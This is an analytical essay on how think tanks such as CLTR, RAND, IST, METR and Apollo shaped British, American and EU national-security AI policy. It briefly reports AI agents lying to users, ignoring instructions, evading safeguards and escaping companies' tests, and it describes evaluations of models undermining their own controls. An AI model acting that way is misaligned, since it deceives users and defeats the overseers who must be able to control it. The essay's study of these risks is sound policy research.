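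CLTR's main known donors also support AI safety work in America, where their gifts to RAND have caused a dispute. Open Philanthropy gave it £4 million over three years and promised to match up to £3 million from other donors. If CLTR raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million of the £10 million total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLTR more than $2.8 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

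CLTR became known in June 2021 for *Future Proof*, a report on the worst risks facing Britain (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021). The report compared the moment with 1945, when the country rebuilt its economy and founded its health service. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book about existential risk, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which named engineered diseases, laboratory leaks and misuse of AI as the key threats. The report rated how much attention the government was paying to each risk and estimated the cost of the remedies, in time for the next round of departmental budgets.

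They also wanted governments to appoint a chief risk officer, as Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) reported. Banks have such an officer because managers who profit from a risk are poor judges of it. Creating this post is much easier for officials than deciding what they owe to future generations.

"Resilience" was a good word to choose during a pandemic, because officials already worked on floods, power cuts and disease under that heading and accepted that an unlikely event could deserve a plan. But resilience means recovering from a disaster, and recovery is impossible after extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. CLTR also recommends prevention, but an official could follow much of its advice on emergencies without asking whether a company should build a particular system at all.

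### What the government did with the proposals

In 2024 CLTR's Shaffer Shane proposed a central system for reporting AI incidents. It would start with the most urgent gap and might eventually collect reports from every British regulator. It would also coordinate the response to major incidents, investigate their causes and look for early signs of larger harms (ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*). The incidents ranged from bias and misaligned agents to public services that wrongly cut off benefits (Government Technology's *Government needs AI incident reporting system, says think tank*).

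CLTR's September 2025 paper *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Whittaker, called for legislation that would let ministers demand information from AI companies during a crisis, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It also called for companies to report serious incidents and for the government to publish a national AI security strategy, modeled on the existing strategy for biological threats.

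If attackers were using a chatbot to shut down hospital computers, a minister with such powers could order the developer to cut off access in Britain, instead of only asking it to block the attackers. The order would be much less effective if the attackers had already downloaded an open-weight model, or if the developer was a foreign company that refused to obey.

| Proposal | Position in November 2026 |
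|---|---|
| Chief risk officer (2021) | A related post, head of resilience, has existed since 2022 |
| Central incident reporting (2024) | No mandatory system; ministers are considering reports of near misses |
| Emergency powers (2025) | No power to halt a model's deployment; response plans are in preparation |
| National AI security strategy (2025) | A taskforce reports to the prime minister; the Commons committee still wants a clear legislative strategy |

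The government moved toward several of these ideas in October 2026. Narayan announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said ministers might strengthen a cybersecurity bill before Parliament to cover near misses and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that an incident involving agents could spread faster and further than the incidents governments usually prepare for. CLTR had based its case for emergency powers on a similar concern.

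A week later the government proposed an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent more of them, with details left to later regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the same clause as giving broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Both may be right, since a broadly written clause can support narrow regulations now and much wider ones later.

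Others made similar requests to CLTR's. In January, PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to halt frontier AI development, had urged Parliament to make the same bill cover AI failures. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). AI agents had also escaped from several companies' tests that summer. CLTR had already made its proposals by then, so it had a usable plan ready when ministers became interested, but ministers might well have acted without it.

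Loss-of-control scenarios also appear in a risk register kept by the government's science department. The most prominent register, the public National Risk Register, instead lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Jarvis, 2026). This matters because emergency planners rehearse specific scenarios and cannot rehearse a long-term challenge.

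### Looking for scheming on social media

In *Scheming in the wild*, CLTR's Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to detect scheming outside laboratories. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. AISI funded the research, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*.

The researchers analyzed public information, a method borrowed from intelligence work. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI and behavior such as lying, and kept those with a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They scored each report out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behavior, removed duplicates, and counted every case that scored at least five. They identified 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts from between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, but some agents had ignored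 direct instructions, evaded safeguards or lied to users.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9 times over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7 times, so growing interest in the subject does not easily explain the increase. The increase could also have come from far more people using agents, which have more opportunities to misbehave than chatbots do. The study can't distinguish this from a change in the models themselves. It also doesn't show how common scheming is, because the researchers searched for it and most harmless conversations are never posted on X.

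The method's advantage in emergencies is speed. The researchers hope to detect an incident within minutes, whereas European law gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious one. But a user has to notice the misbehavior and post about it, so the method mostly finds scheming that has failed. A model that deceived everyone would not appear in the data, and an engineer at a power station would probably not post screenshots of a dangerous fault.

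CLTR has since turned the study into an observatory, which had recorded more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents", as the newspaper Eastern Eye (2026) calls them, in 2026 by the time of its report. In one, someone lost a place on a list because of an AI system, which apologized but could not undo the damage. That is a real failure, but people could presumably still switch the system off. If officials hear such cases described as loss of control every week, they may take the phrase less seriously when they need to.

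### RUSI, CETaS and RAND Europe

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) has used the language of security since the Duke of Wellington founded it in 1831 to study military affairs. Its main audience is still military officers, officials and defense companies. Its funding comes from government and European research contracts, foundations, companies and membership fees.

*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020), by Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Ardi Janjeva, is one of RUSI's best-known studies of AI. It answered a question from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, about how spies could use the technology. Babuta and his colleagues saw promise in using AI to automate office work, defend networks and sort large amounts of data, but doubted that it could predict which individuals would become terrorists. The threats they described came from people using AI, for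 example to make fake videos or malware. RUSI has also worked on policing algorithms, financial crime and military uses of AI. Little, if any, of this work has dealt with loss of control over AI.

Babuta and Janjeva later moved to the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. CETaS is closer to government than CLTR and more specialized than RUSI. CETaS and CLTR together wrote a guide to AI risk for policymakers (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). One of its five authors was Shahar Avin, who had helped create the role-playing game Intelligence Rising. The guide is a rare paper written jointly by researchers from the defense and existential-risk communities.

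CETaS's more recent work is closer to RUSI's subjects. In February 2026 it urged ministers to prepare for AI-generated disinformation after terrorist attacks and similar crises (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). CETaS and CLTR have both asked for AI crisis plans, CETaS for crises in which people use AI to spread lies after an attack and CLTR for crises that AI itself may cause.

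RAND Europe works mostly for governments and other public bodies. It has RAND's experience with crisis exercises and worked with AISI on the European ones, but advising the British government is not its main work.

CLTR and RUSI have nearly opposite strengths. CLTR set out to address a danger and then had to find officials whose duties covered it. It can work on loss of control for years without a customer, but only while a few donors who share its concerns keep funding it. RUSI already had an audience and works on AI where it bears on problems that audience already has. A general is more likely to trust RUSI's advice than CLTR's, but generals and intelligence chiefs have seldom asked RUSI about misalignment.

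An old institute can take up AI safety once governments treat it as their business. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute founded in 1920, took it up in 2026. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), Chatham House's Krasodomski took a warning from Anthropic seriously but did not want it to entrench American companies or worsen the rivalry with Beijing. In December, Krasodomski argued that Britain should use its coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek global safeguards against loss of control. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

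### From "safety" to "security"

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ministers had founded the institute to study advanced AI, and they themselves now described its purpose in terms that police, soldiers and spies use for their own work.

Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Each of these involves a human wrongdoer, but in a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle also warned of risks "from the models themselves", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The government did explicitly drop bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus.

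Supporters presented the change as a clarification. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start, and Kyle called the changes "the logical next step" (Sims). The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and agreed to work with the defense ministry's research laboratory (Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025)) and the National Cyber Security Centre. These partners have secret information about attackers that a civilian research institute would otherwise struggle to get.

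Others saw the renaming as a narrowing of the institute's focus. The old name covered a wider range of harms, including misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, described a shift from building reliable and ethical systems to fighting attacks and crime. Britain and the United States had also just refused to sign an international agreement on AI, which added to the suspicion (Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*).

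The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, had a different objection. It saw the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models, and warned that security flaws in these models could endanger the country. An institute that helps the armed forces adopt AI may find it harder to tell them that a model is unfit for use.

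Later events support the critics on bias and social harms but not on loss of control. AISI went on to fund CLTR's study of scheming, and in October 2026 ministers named loss of control as a reason to strengthen the cybersecurity bill. Misaligned agents fit under "security" in a way that discrimination does not, because an agent that evades its overseers looks a lot like an intruder.

CLTR's own proposals changed in a similar way. In 2024 it wanted the government to hear about discrimination and wrongly stopped benefits as well as misaligned agents. *Preparing for AI security incidents*, its 2025 report, came out seven months after the institute changed its name and concentrated on attacks, infrastructure and other acute emergencies. CLTR may simply have chosen a different subject, and ministers need special powers more urgently for a failing power grid than for a faulty benefits system. But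 someone who loses benefits because of a software error, a case the 2024 proposal clearly covered, would be hard to fit into the 2025 one.

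## Whether think-tank reports change national security AI policy

CLTR cannot easily show that British ministers acted because of its proposals, and almost every claim that a think tank changed policy has the same problem.

Official documents tend to have many authors and cite few sources. The people who write about AI and national security read one another's drafts, attend the same meetings and move between think tanks, companies and government, so an idea in a regulation may have no single source. Think tanks also have reason to claim credit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026), for example, is a fundraising appeal with the subtitle "IST's Impact". Donors reasonably want to know what their money achieved, but a think tank seeking donations has little incentive to say that a law would have passed without its work.

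The American sociologist Carol Weiss argued in the 1970s that officials seldom apply a study's findings directly to a decision. More often, ideas from many studies gradually change how they think about a problem, and afterwards they cannot name the studies. Weiss called this the "enlightenment" function of research, though she recognized that wrong ideas can spread in the same way. If Weiss is right, a search for citations will miss much of the effect of RAND's or IST's work. But a think tank could also use the theory to claim influence that nobody can disprove.

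The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews about American health and transportation policy. Kingdon found that policy tends to change when officials are worried about a problem, somebody has a proposal ready, and the politics are favorable. Timing matters because such a "window" may close quickly. A think tank with a finished proposal can therefore influence what officials do even if it played no part in making them act.

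### What each method can establish

Process tracing is the most thorough way to investigate a claim of influence. A researcher lists the steps that must have happened if a report changed a decision, then looks for evidence of each one. For instance, an official must have received the report or heard its argument before deciding, but evidence of this proves little because officials receive many reports. A dated draft would be much stronger evidence if it showed an official replacing one provision with another and citing the report as the reason.

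Timing is most useful for ruling out claims that a report changed policy. In July 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, found that 96 percent of the security practitioners they surveyed wanted humans to make such decisions. But the survey came out on September 2, so its publication cannot have persuaded the committee. A publication date can also make a report look too late to have had influence when it wasn't. Nevo and colleagues published their final report on model weights in 2024, but an interim version had been available since 2023.

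Shared wording is strong evidence of influence only when it is distinctive. Suppose a researcher starts with a 25 percent chance that a report influenced a regulation, then finds that both call for safety tests. If regulators would include such tests 90 percent of the time with the report's influence and 60 percent of the time without it, the match raises the chance only to 33 percent. If the regulation instead uses an unusual term from the report, which would happen 60 percent of the time with influence and 2 percent without, the chance rises to 91 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why the overlap Senator Cruz found between the executive order and a RAND scientist's recommendations was weaker evidence than it looked.

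Interviews can uncover conversations that no document records. But people forget, and many want their work to have mattered. An interview is most convincing when someone credits a rival or admits that their own report made no difference.

Four grades are useful for comparing the cases:

- **Cited:** an official document names the work.
- **Wording adopted:** the document uses the work's distinctive terms or structure.
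- **Decision changed:** officials chose something they probably would not have chosen otherwise.
- **Behavior changed:** companies or agencies act differently as a result.

A case can skip grades, because a report can lead officials to change a decision even if they never cite it. Officials can also cite a report that had no effect on what they decided.

### RAND's levels in the European code of practice

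The clearest official trace of RAND's security levels is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the market, a company that has signed the code has to send the EU's AI Office a report describing its security goal, the measures it has taken, and how far these match international standards or other guidance. The passage gives only one example of such guidance, the "RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

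The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had gone further. It set RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, as the minimum and mentioned SL4 and SL5 as examples of higher goals. The final version, four months later, uses RAND's scale only as an example. A company states which attackers it intends to stop, and either follows the code's own list of measures or justifies its alternatives. The final code still keeps the scale's basic idea of matching security to a class of attacker.

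It is hard to say who introduced the scale or who weakened it. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the draft, after receiving 427 submissions to a first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, lists RAND and METR among the participants. The scale could also have reached the drafters through Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards and had long been concerned about advanced AI, or through companies that already used RAND's terms in their safety policies.

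Other participants claimed success too. HackerOne, a company that recruits outside hackers to find security flaws, had recommended practices such as red teaming, and its *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that many of the company's recommendations are "reflected in the final text". That may be true, but red teaming was already common practice and many people would have recommended it. RAND has a better claim to influence because the code names its report.

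Comparing industry submissions with the final code gives only limited evidence of influence. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission, asked the drafters to remove the duty to report near misses. The final code's reporting commitment covers serious incidents, while near misses remain a possible reason for updating a model report. This is consistent with industry getting what it wanted, but other submissions may have made the same request. The submission also asked for the security commitment to be merged with others, but it did not object to RAND's levels, so it does little to explain why SL3 is no longer the minimum.

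The code is voluntary, but CSET thinks it may shape what the rest of the world expects of frontier developers. Companies have a strong reason to sign because following the code is a recognized way to comply with a binding law, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years but publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks. The records could show whether a company tightened its security because of the code, but outsiders cannot read them. The evidence therefore supports "cited" for the final code and "wording adopted" for the draft, but not yet "behavior changed".

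### Four American documents and an executive order

American policy documents from the same period cover many of the same subjects, but the evidence that RAND influenced them is much weaker.

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to work out how foreign actors could compromise the AI supply chain. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers that the military and intelligence agencies could use. Both aims fit RAND's work closely, but neither document mentions RAND's five security levels, and the government had been protecting secrets from foreign spies for decades before RAND wrote about model weights.

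The chip-export rule of January 2025 went further than either document by putting the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control. The rule was consistent with RAND's view that weights are worth stealing, but the companies that owned the weights and the officials who had already restricted chips also held that view. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, two days before most companies would have had to comply. Even if RAND influenced the rule, it had little time to change anyone's behavior.

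The defense act for fiscal 2026 created a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes AGI. Nine months before the act became law, RAND's Jim Mitre had told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the next defense strategy should prepare for AGI. Given its timing and audience, the testimony could have influenced the act, but leaders of AI companies were also telling Congress that AGI was close, so the steering committee could easily have come about without RAND. Drafts or staff emails that mention the testimony would make the case for RAND's influence much stronger.

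A future standard for secure data centers would be a better test of RAND's influence. Background checks and isolated networks wouldn't indicate that influence, since many security experts would recommend them. But if the standard limited outgoing data to a yearly percentage of the size of the weights, or required a fixed number of independent layers of defense, RAND would be a likely source. RAND's own follow-up work, such as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' extension of the scale to algorithmic insights, shows that RAND found the scale useful but isn't evidence that the government did.

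RAND's influence is easier to establish in Executive Order 14110, which RAND staff helped to draft and President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4 required developers of the largest models to report who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Jeff Alstott, who worked on the order, and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, both helped write RAND's 2023 interim report on that subject. The ideas behind the report probably influenced the order too, but this seems to have happened through people who helped write the order, and the published report may have mattered little. This case plausibly reaches "decision changed", although the order never names RAND.

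### ATLAS in official guidance

ATLAS has more official citations than the security levels, but most of them do little more than refer readers to it. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists ATLAS as a reference, along with an attack taxonomy from NIST (the US standards agency), guidance from Singapore and three lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. In 2024, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies also listed ATLAS as a reference in their joint guidance on deploying AI systems.

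A place in such a list means that officials consider the catalogue respectable and relevant, not that an agency defended a system differently because of ATLAS. The presence of NIST's own taxonomy also suggests that officials could have described these attacks without MITRE. American citations deserve some extra caution because MITRE runs research centers for several of the agencies that write such guidance, including NIST, so an agency may be citing its own contractor.

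Daily practice would provide better evidence. If a CISA analyst labels an attack with an ATLAS number and a hospital uses that number to look up a defense, ATLAS has changed behavior. Contracts that require suppliers to test for particular ATLAS techniques would also be evidence, and someone could count them.

Like ATLAS, the British work leaves out misalignment. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* states that it focuses on cyber risks to AI "rather than wider issues such as safety", which made ATLAS a natural source for it.

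### What outlived Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. Some parts ended immediately, but others continued under new names or in other institutions' rules.

| Element of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reports by developers of the largest models on training, tests and security | The federal duty ended; the Commerce Department never finished the permanent rule it had proposed in September 2024 |
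| Threshold of 10^26 computing operations for the largest models | The January 2025 chip-export rule used it; so did California's 2025 law on frontier models |
| Testing and guidance by NIST | The AI Safety Institute, which did much of this work, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| A chief AI officer in each major agency | The Trump administration kept these officers |
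| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the AI Action Plan again called for screening |

The reporting requirement was the part of the order most closely connected with RAND, and it was also the easiest to remove. It depended on a president's use of emergency production powers, and when a new president stopped using them for this purpose, no statute required the companies to keep reporting. The chief AI officers had jobs and staff, and the new administration had a reason to keep them because it wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly. NIST's testing group survived by dropping the word "safety" from its name, much as its British counterpart did.

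California's law shows how an idea can survive outside the federal government. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it uses the same numerical threshold as Biden's order. Lawmakers could have picked many other numbers, so the match is good evidence that the order influenced later law. It is much weaker evidence of RAND's influence, since nobody has shown that RAND proposed the number.

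Technical standards may last longer than orders or state laws because companies build them into products and contracts. The UK's *Government response on cyber security for AI* describes a plan to make a voluntary code the basis for a global standard, and the European standards body ETSI published a version in 2025. A new British government could not withdraw the ETSI standard, even if it withdrew its own code.

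Some beliefs also persisted after the change of president. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, Ball (2026) and a co-author from the other party wrote that AI poses "immediate risks to national security". The two had guided AI policy under very different presidents. Their agreement fits Weiss's theory well, but two advisers who read the same news and met the same companies could have reached it without any think tank.

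Policymakers can also adopt the vocabulary of AI safety without sharing the field's priorities. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has the same meaning there as in AI safety, the Pentagon's leaders were using the field's own term to explain why they would go faster.

### What security practitioners believed in 2026

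Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors at IST and a forecasting institute surveyed 111 people between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work. Eighty-seven percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

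| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats from AI most often ranked in the top three | Misuse by adversaries, 72 percent; automated disinformation, 51 percent |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI | In the top three for 39 percent |
| AGI-like systems by 2035 | 80 percent expected them |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33 percent; middle half of answers from 15 to 75 percent |
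| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance |

Loss of control was clearly no longer a fringe subject among the respondents, although more of them worried about misuse, as one would expect in a profession that deals with enemies. The median of 33 percent is harder to interpret, because an agent operates outside human control whether it escapes from a test for an afternoon or can never be stopped. Far fewer respondents expected a catastrophe, so many of them probably had something less than permanent loss of control in mind.

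The sample limits what anyone can conclude about officials in general. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 93 percent of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. At most about 97 respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 percent or higher. Those respondents would be 28 percent of the people invited if everyone who did not complete the survey had put the chance below 10 percent. That assumption is extreme, but people who think AI risk is exaggerated had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions, even for $150.

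The most prominent finding from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rests on even fewer people. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) said that "a majority of national security experts" saw the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions needed for that comparison. About 34 of them, or 31 percent of the whole sample, put the risk at or above their limit, and nine of the 34 put both in the same range.

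The numbers also changed when they were repeated. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker reported that 70 percent thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons and that 33 percent thought it would within two or three years. Those figures add up to 103 percent, but in the survey report itself, about two-thirds of respondents gave one answer or the other.

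A separate survey, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), supports the general picture. Almost all the experts agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI, and there was great uncertainty about how capable frontier AI would become. The survey is useful because CFR chose its own experts. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also had FLI's support, so an official should not count it and IST's survey as wholly independent warnings.

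Neither survey can show that think tanks caused these beliefs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* noted that little earlier research existed on what security officials thought about AGI, so there is no good baseline. None of the survey's 58 findings concerns where respondents got their opinions. IST could learn more by surveying the same people again and asking which reports they had read and which exercises they had attended. Even then, cause would be hard to establish, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

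OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, six days after the survey closed, so the many public reports about escaped agents were not the cause of these answers. A second survey could measure how much those events changed opinions, with the first as a baseline.

### Events, companies and new capabilities

The escapes show how quickly an event can get officials to act. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, advocacy groups had asked for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Think tanks had spent years preparing plans for such incidents, but none of these responses required one, because Congress could already request briefings and attorneys general already knew how to preserve evidence. If officials later adopt IST's warning levels or one of the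 playbooks from RAND's exercises, the think tanks will have a much better claim to have influenced the response.

Companies are another strong rival explanation for policy changes, because they can brief officials and can sell them products or refuse to. Early in 2026, Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Within a few months, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, members of Congress had introduced three bills that would write the company's restrictions into federal law. Few think-tank reports have been followed by such closely matching proposals. Survey respondents worried that the government's dependence on industry expertise could lead to regulatory capture, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

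New model capabilities may influence policy more than anything else. An official who sees a model find a serious flaw in government software doesn't need RAND to explain the danger. Anthropic released a new Claude Mythos model while IST was still collecting answers, and IST's researchers acknowledge that such releases may have influenced the answers. Capabilities can also change beliefs in several countries and both American parties at once, which a think tank in Washington would struggle to do.

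These explanations imply that think tanks have less influence than many of them claim, and that they mostly affect which measures officials choose once something else has made them act. The influence of RAND's security levels and ATLAS is the easiest to trace publicly because officials can cite them by name and copy parts of them. Help with drafting, as with Executive Order 14110, probably changes decisions more, but the public rarely sees it and the next president can undo the result. The evidence is weakest for threat assessments and crisis exercises because they mainly change what officials think, which almost nobody has measured.

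Some of the missing evidence may appear later, as it did for Kennedy's decision to put locks on nuclear weapons. Starting in January 2030, the public can request records from Biden's White House, including any drafts of Section 4, although the law allows a president to keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years.

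## Funding established defense research centers or building independent AI safety organizations

Funders must decide every year where to give, long before they can learn from archives what their earlier grants achieved. A donor worried about losing control of AI can fund an established center such as RAND or a new organization that works almost entirely on AI risk.

### What one more million dollars buys

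A million dollars pays for about four people for a year at either RAND or METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models. RAND took in $556 million in fiscal 2025 and had roughly 2,300 staff, or about $240,000 a person. METR had a budget of around $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a charity database. It had about 35 staff in 2026, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), so its 2025 budget works out at about $235,000 a person. If METR had fewer staff in 2025, each person cost more than that.

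The same four people make a much bigger difference to METR than to RAND. A million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of RAND's revenue but about 12 percent of METR's 2025 budget. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits its hiring because it competes for researchers with AI companies whose pay has soared. Apollo Research, the British organization behind the insider-risk memo, started with eight researchers and engineers and had a $1.4 million funding gap for its first year.

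RAND also already has reviewers, lawyers, a press office and secure rooms, so a donor's money can go straight into a study. A million dollars would buy eight studies at the price a RAND researcher quoted for the Vermont cannabis report in 2014. A new organization has to pay for many of these things before it publishes anything, although an older charity can lend it legal status and handle its accounts, as one did for Apollo until 2026.

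| | RAND | New organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust among officials | Familiar since the 1940s | Have to earn it or borrow it from well-known advisers |
| Clearances | Many cleared staff | No agency sponsor to provide access |
| Speed | 14 months from expert workshop to report on algorithmic insights | One week from METR's last day of work at Anthropic to its assessment |
| Overhead | Shared across a large institution | Own security, legal and fundraising costs |
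| Freedom to publish | Internal review; sponsors may restrict work they pay for | No sponsor, but companies may redact what they disclosed |
| Freedom to advocate | Does not campaign | Can campaign and, within limits, lobby |
| Technical depth | Broad, with strength in security and biology | Narrow; METR lists 27 technical staff |
| Main political or financial risk | Loss of federal contracts | Loss of a few large donors |

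The difference in speed is partly due to subject matter. Advice on protecting research secrets stays useful for years, while an estimate of how fast a company is progressing may be out of date within months.

### A familiar name and its limits

The argument for funding RAND is that officials already listen to it and some of its staff later become officials. The European code of practice cites RAND's report on model weights, and RAND staff helped with a presidential executive order. Few new organizations could hope for either within a couple of years.

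The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to reach the same Washington audience without an established reputation. It began publishing research on reducing the risks of frontier AI in late September 2023. Its funder was Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. On October 20, Matsakis (2023) described IAPS in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* as one of several well-funded new groups, most with ties to effective altruism.

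Politico's first report on RAND's ties to the same donor had come out a week earlier. Journalists were therefore raising much the same concern about RAND, which dates from the 1940s, and IAPS, which had been publishing for about a month. Neither RAND's reputation nor IAPS's newness prevented this scrutiny.

The attacks probably affected the two differently. RAND had more to lose, but its government contracts gave it more protection, and the Pentagon kept hiring it. An agency that dislikes a small institute's donors can easily stop reading its reports.

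New groups can still get Congress's attention. Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, describes the testimony Apollo's chief executive gave to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Two weeks earlier, METR took part in a House committee's briefing on loss-of-control incidents. RAND's Jeff Alstott and Jim Mitre had testified to Senate subcommittees in 2023 and 2025, before AI agents escaped from several companies' tests in the summer of 2026. Those escapes made Apollo's subject urgent, so its invitation is weaker evidence that a small group can get attention in a year without such incidents.

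A young organization can send people into government. CSET was two years old when its staff began moving into the Biden White House, though it had started with far more money and better connections than IAPS.

New organizations have a clear advantage in advocacy. RAND's licensing proposal circulated in Congress with a disclaimer that it was not a RAND report, whereas the Center for AI Safety, also funded by Open Philanthropy, registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023. A donor who already knows which law it wants should fund a group that can openly lobby for it, though lobbying may make officials less likely to trust the group's analysis.

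### Evaluators inside AI companies

Government clearances are of little use inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

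None of these evaluators is a defense research center. The obvious explanation is technical expertise, since METR and Apollo have spent years testing models for dangerous behavior. Another possibility is that companies prefer small evaluators they can easily stop working with.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
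| Subject | Risk assessment | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to agreed subjects | On site, for the tests under review |
| Company's control over reports | No veto; may redact set categories of information | May request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Agreed conditions for embedded staff |

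According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into a category it may redact.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes conditions that bar Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said.

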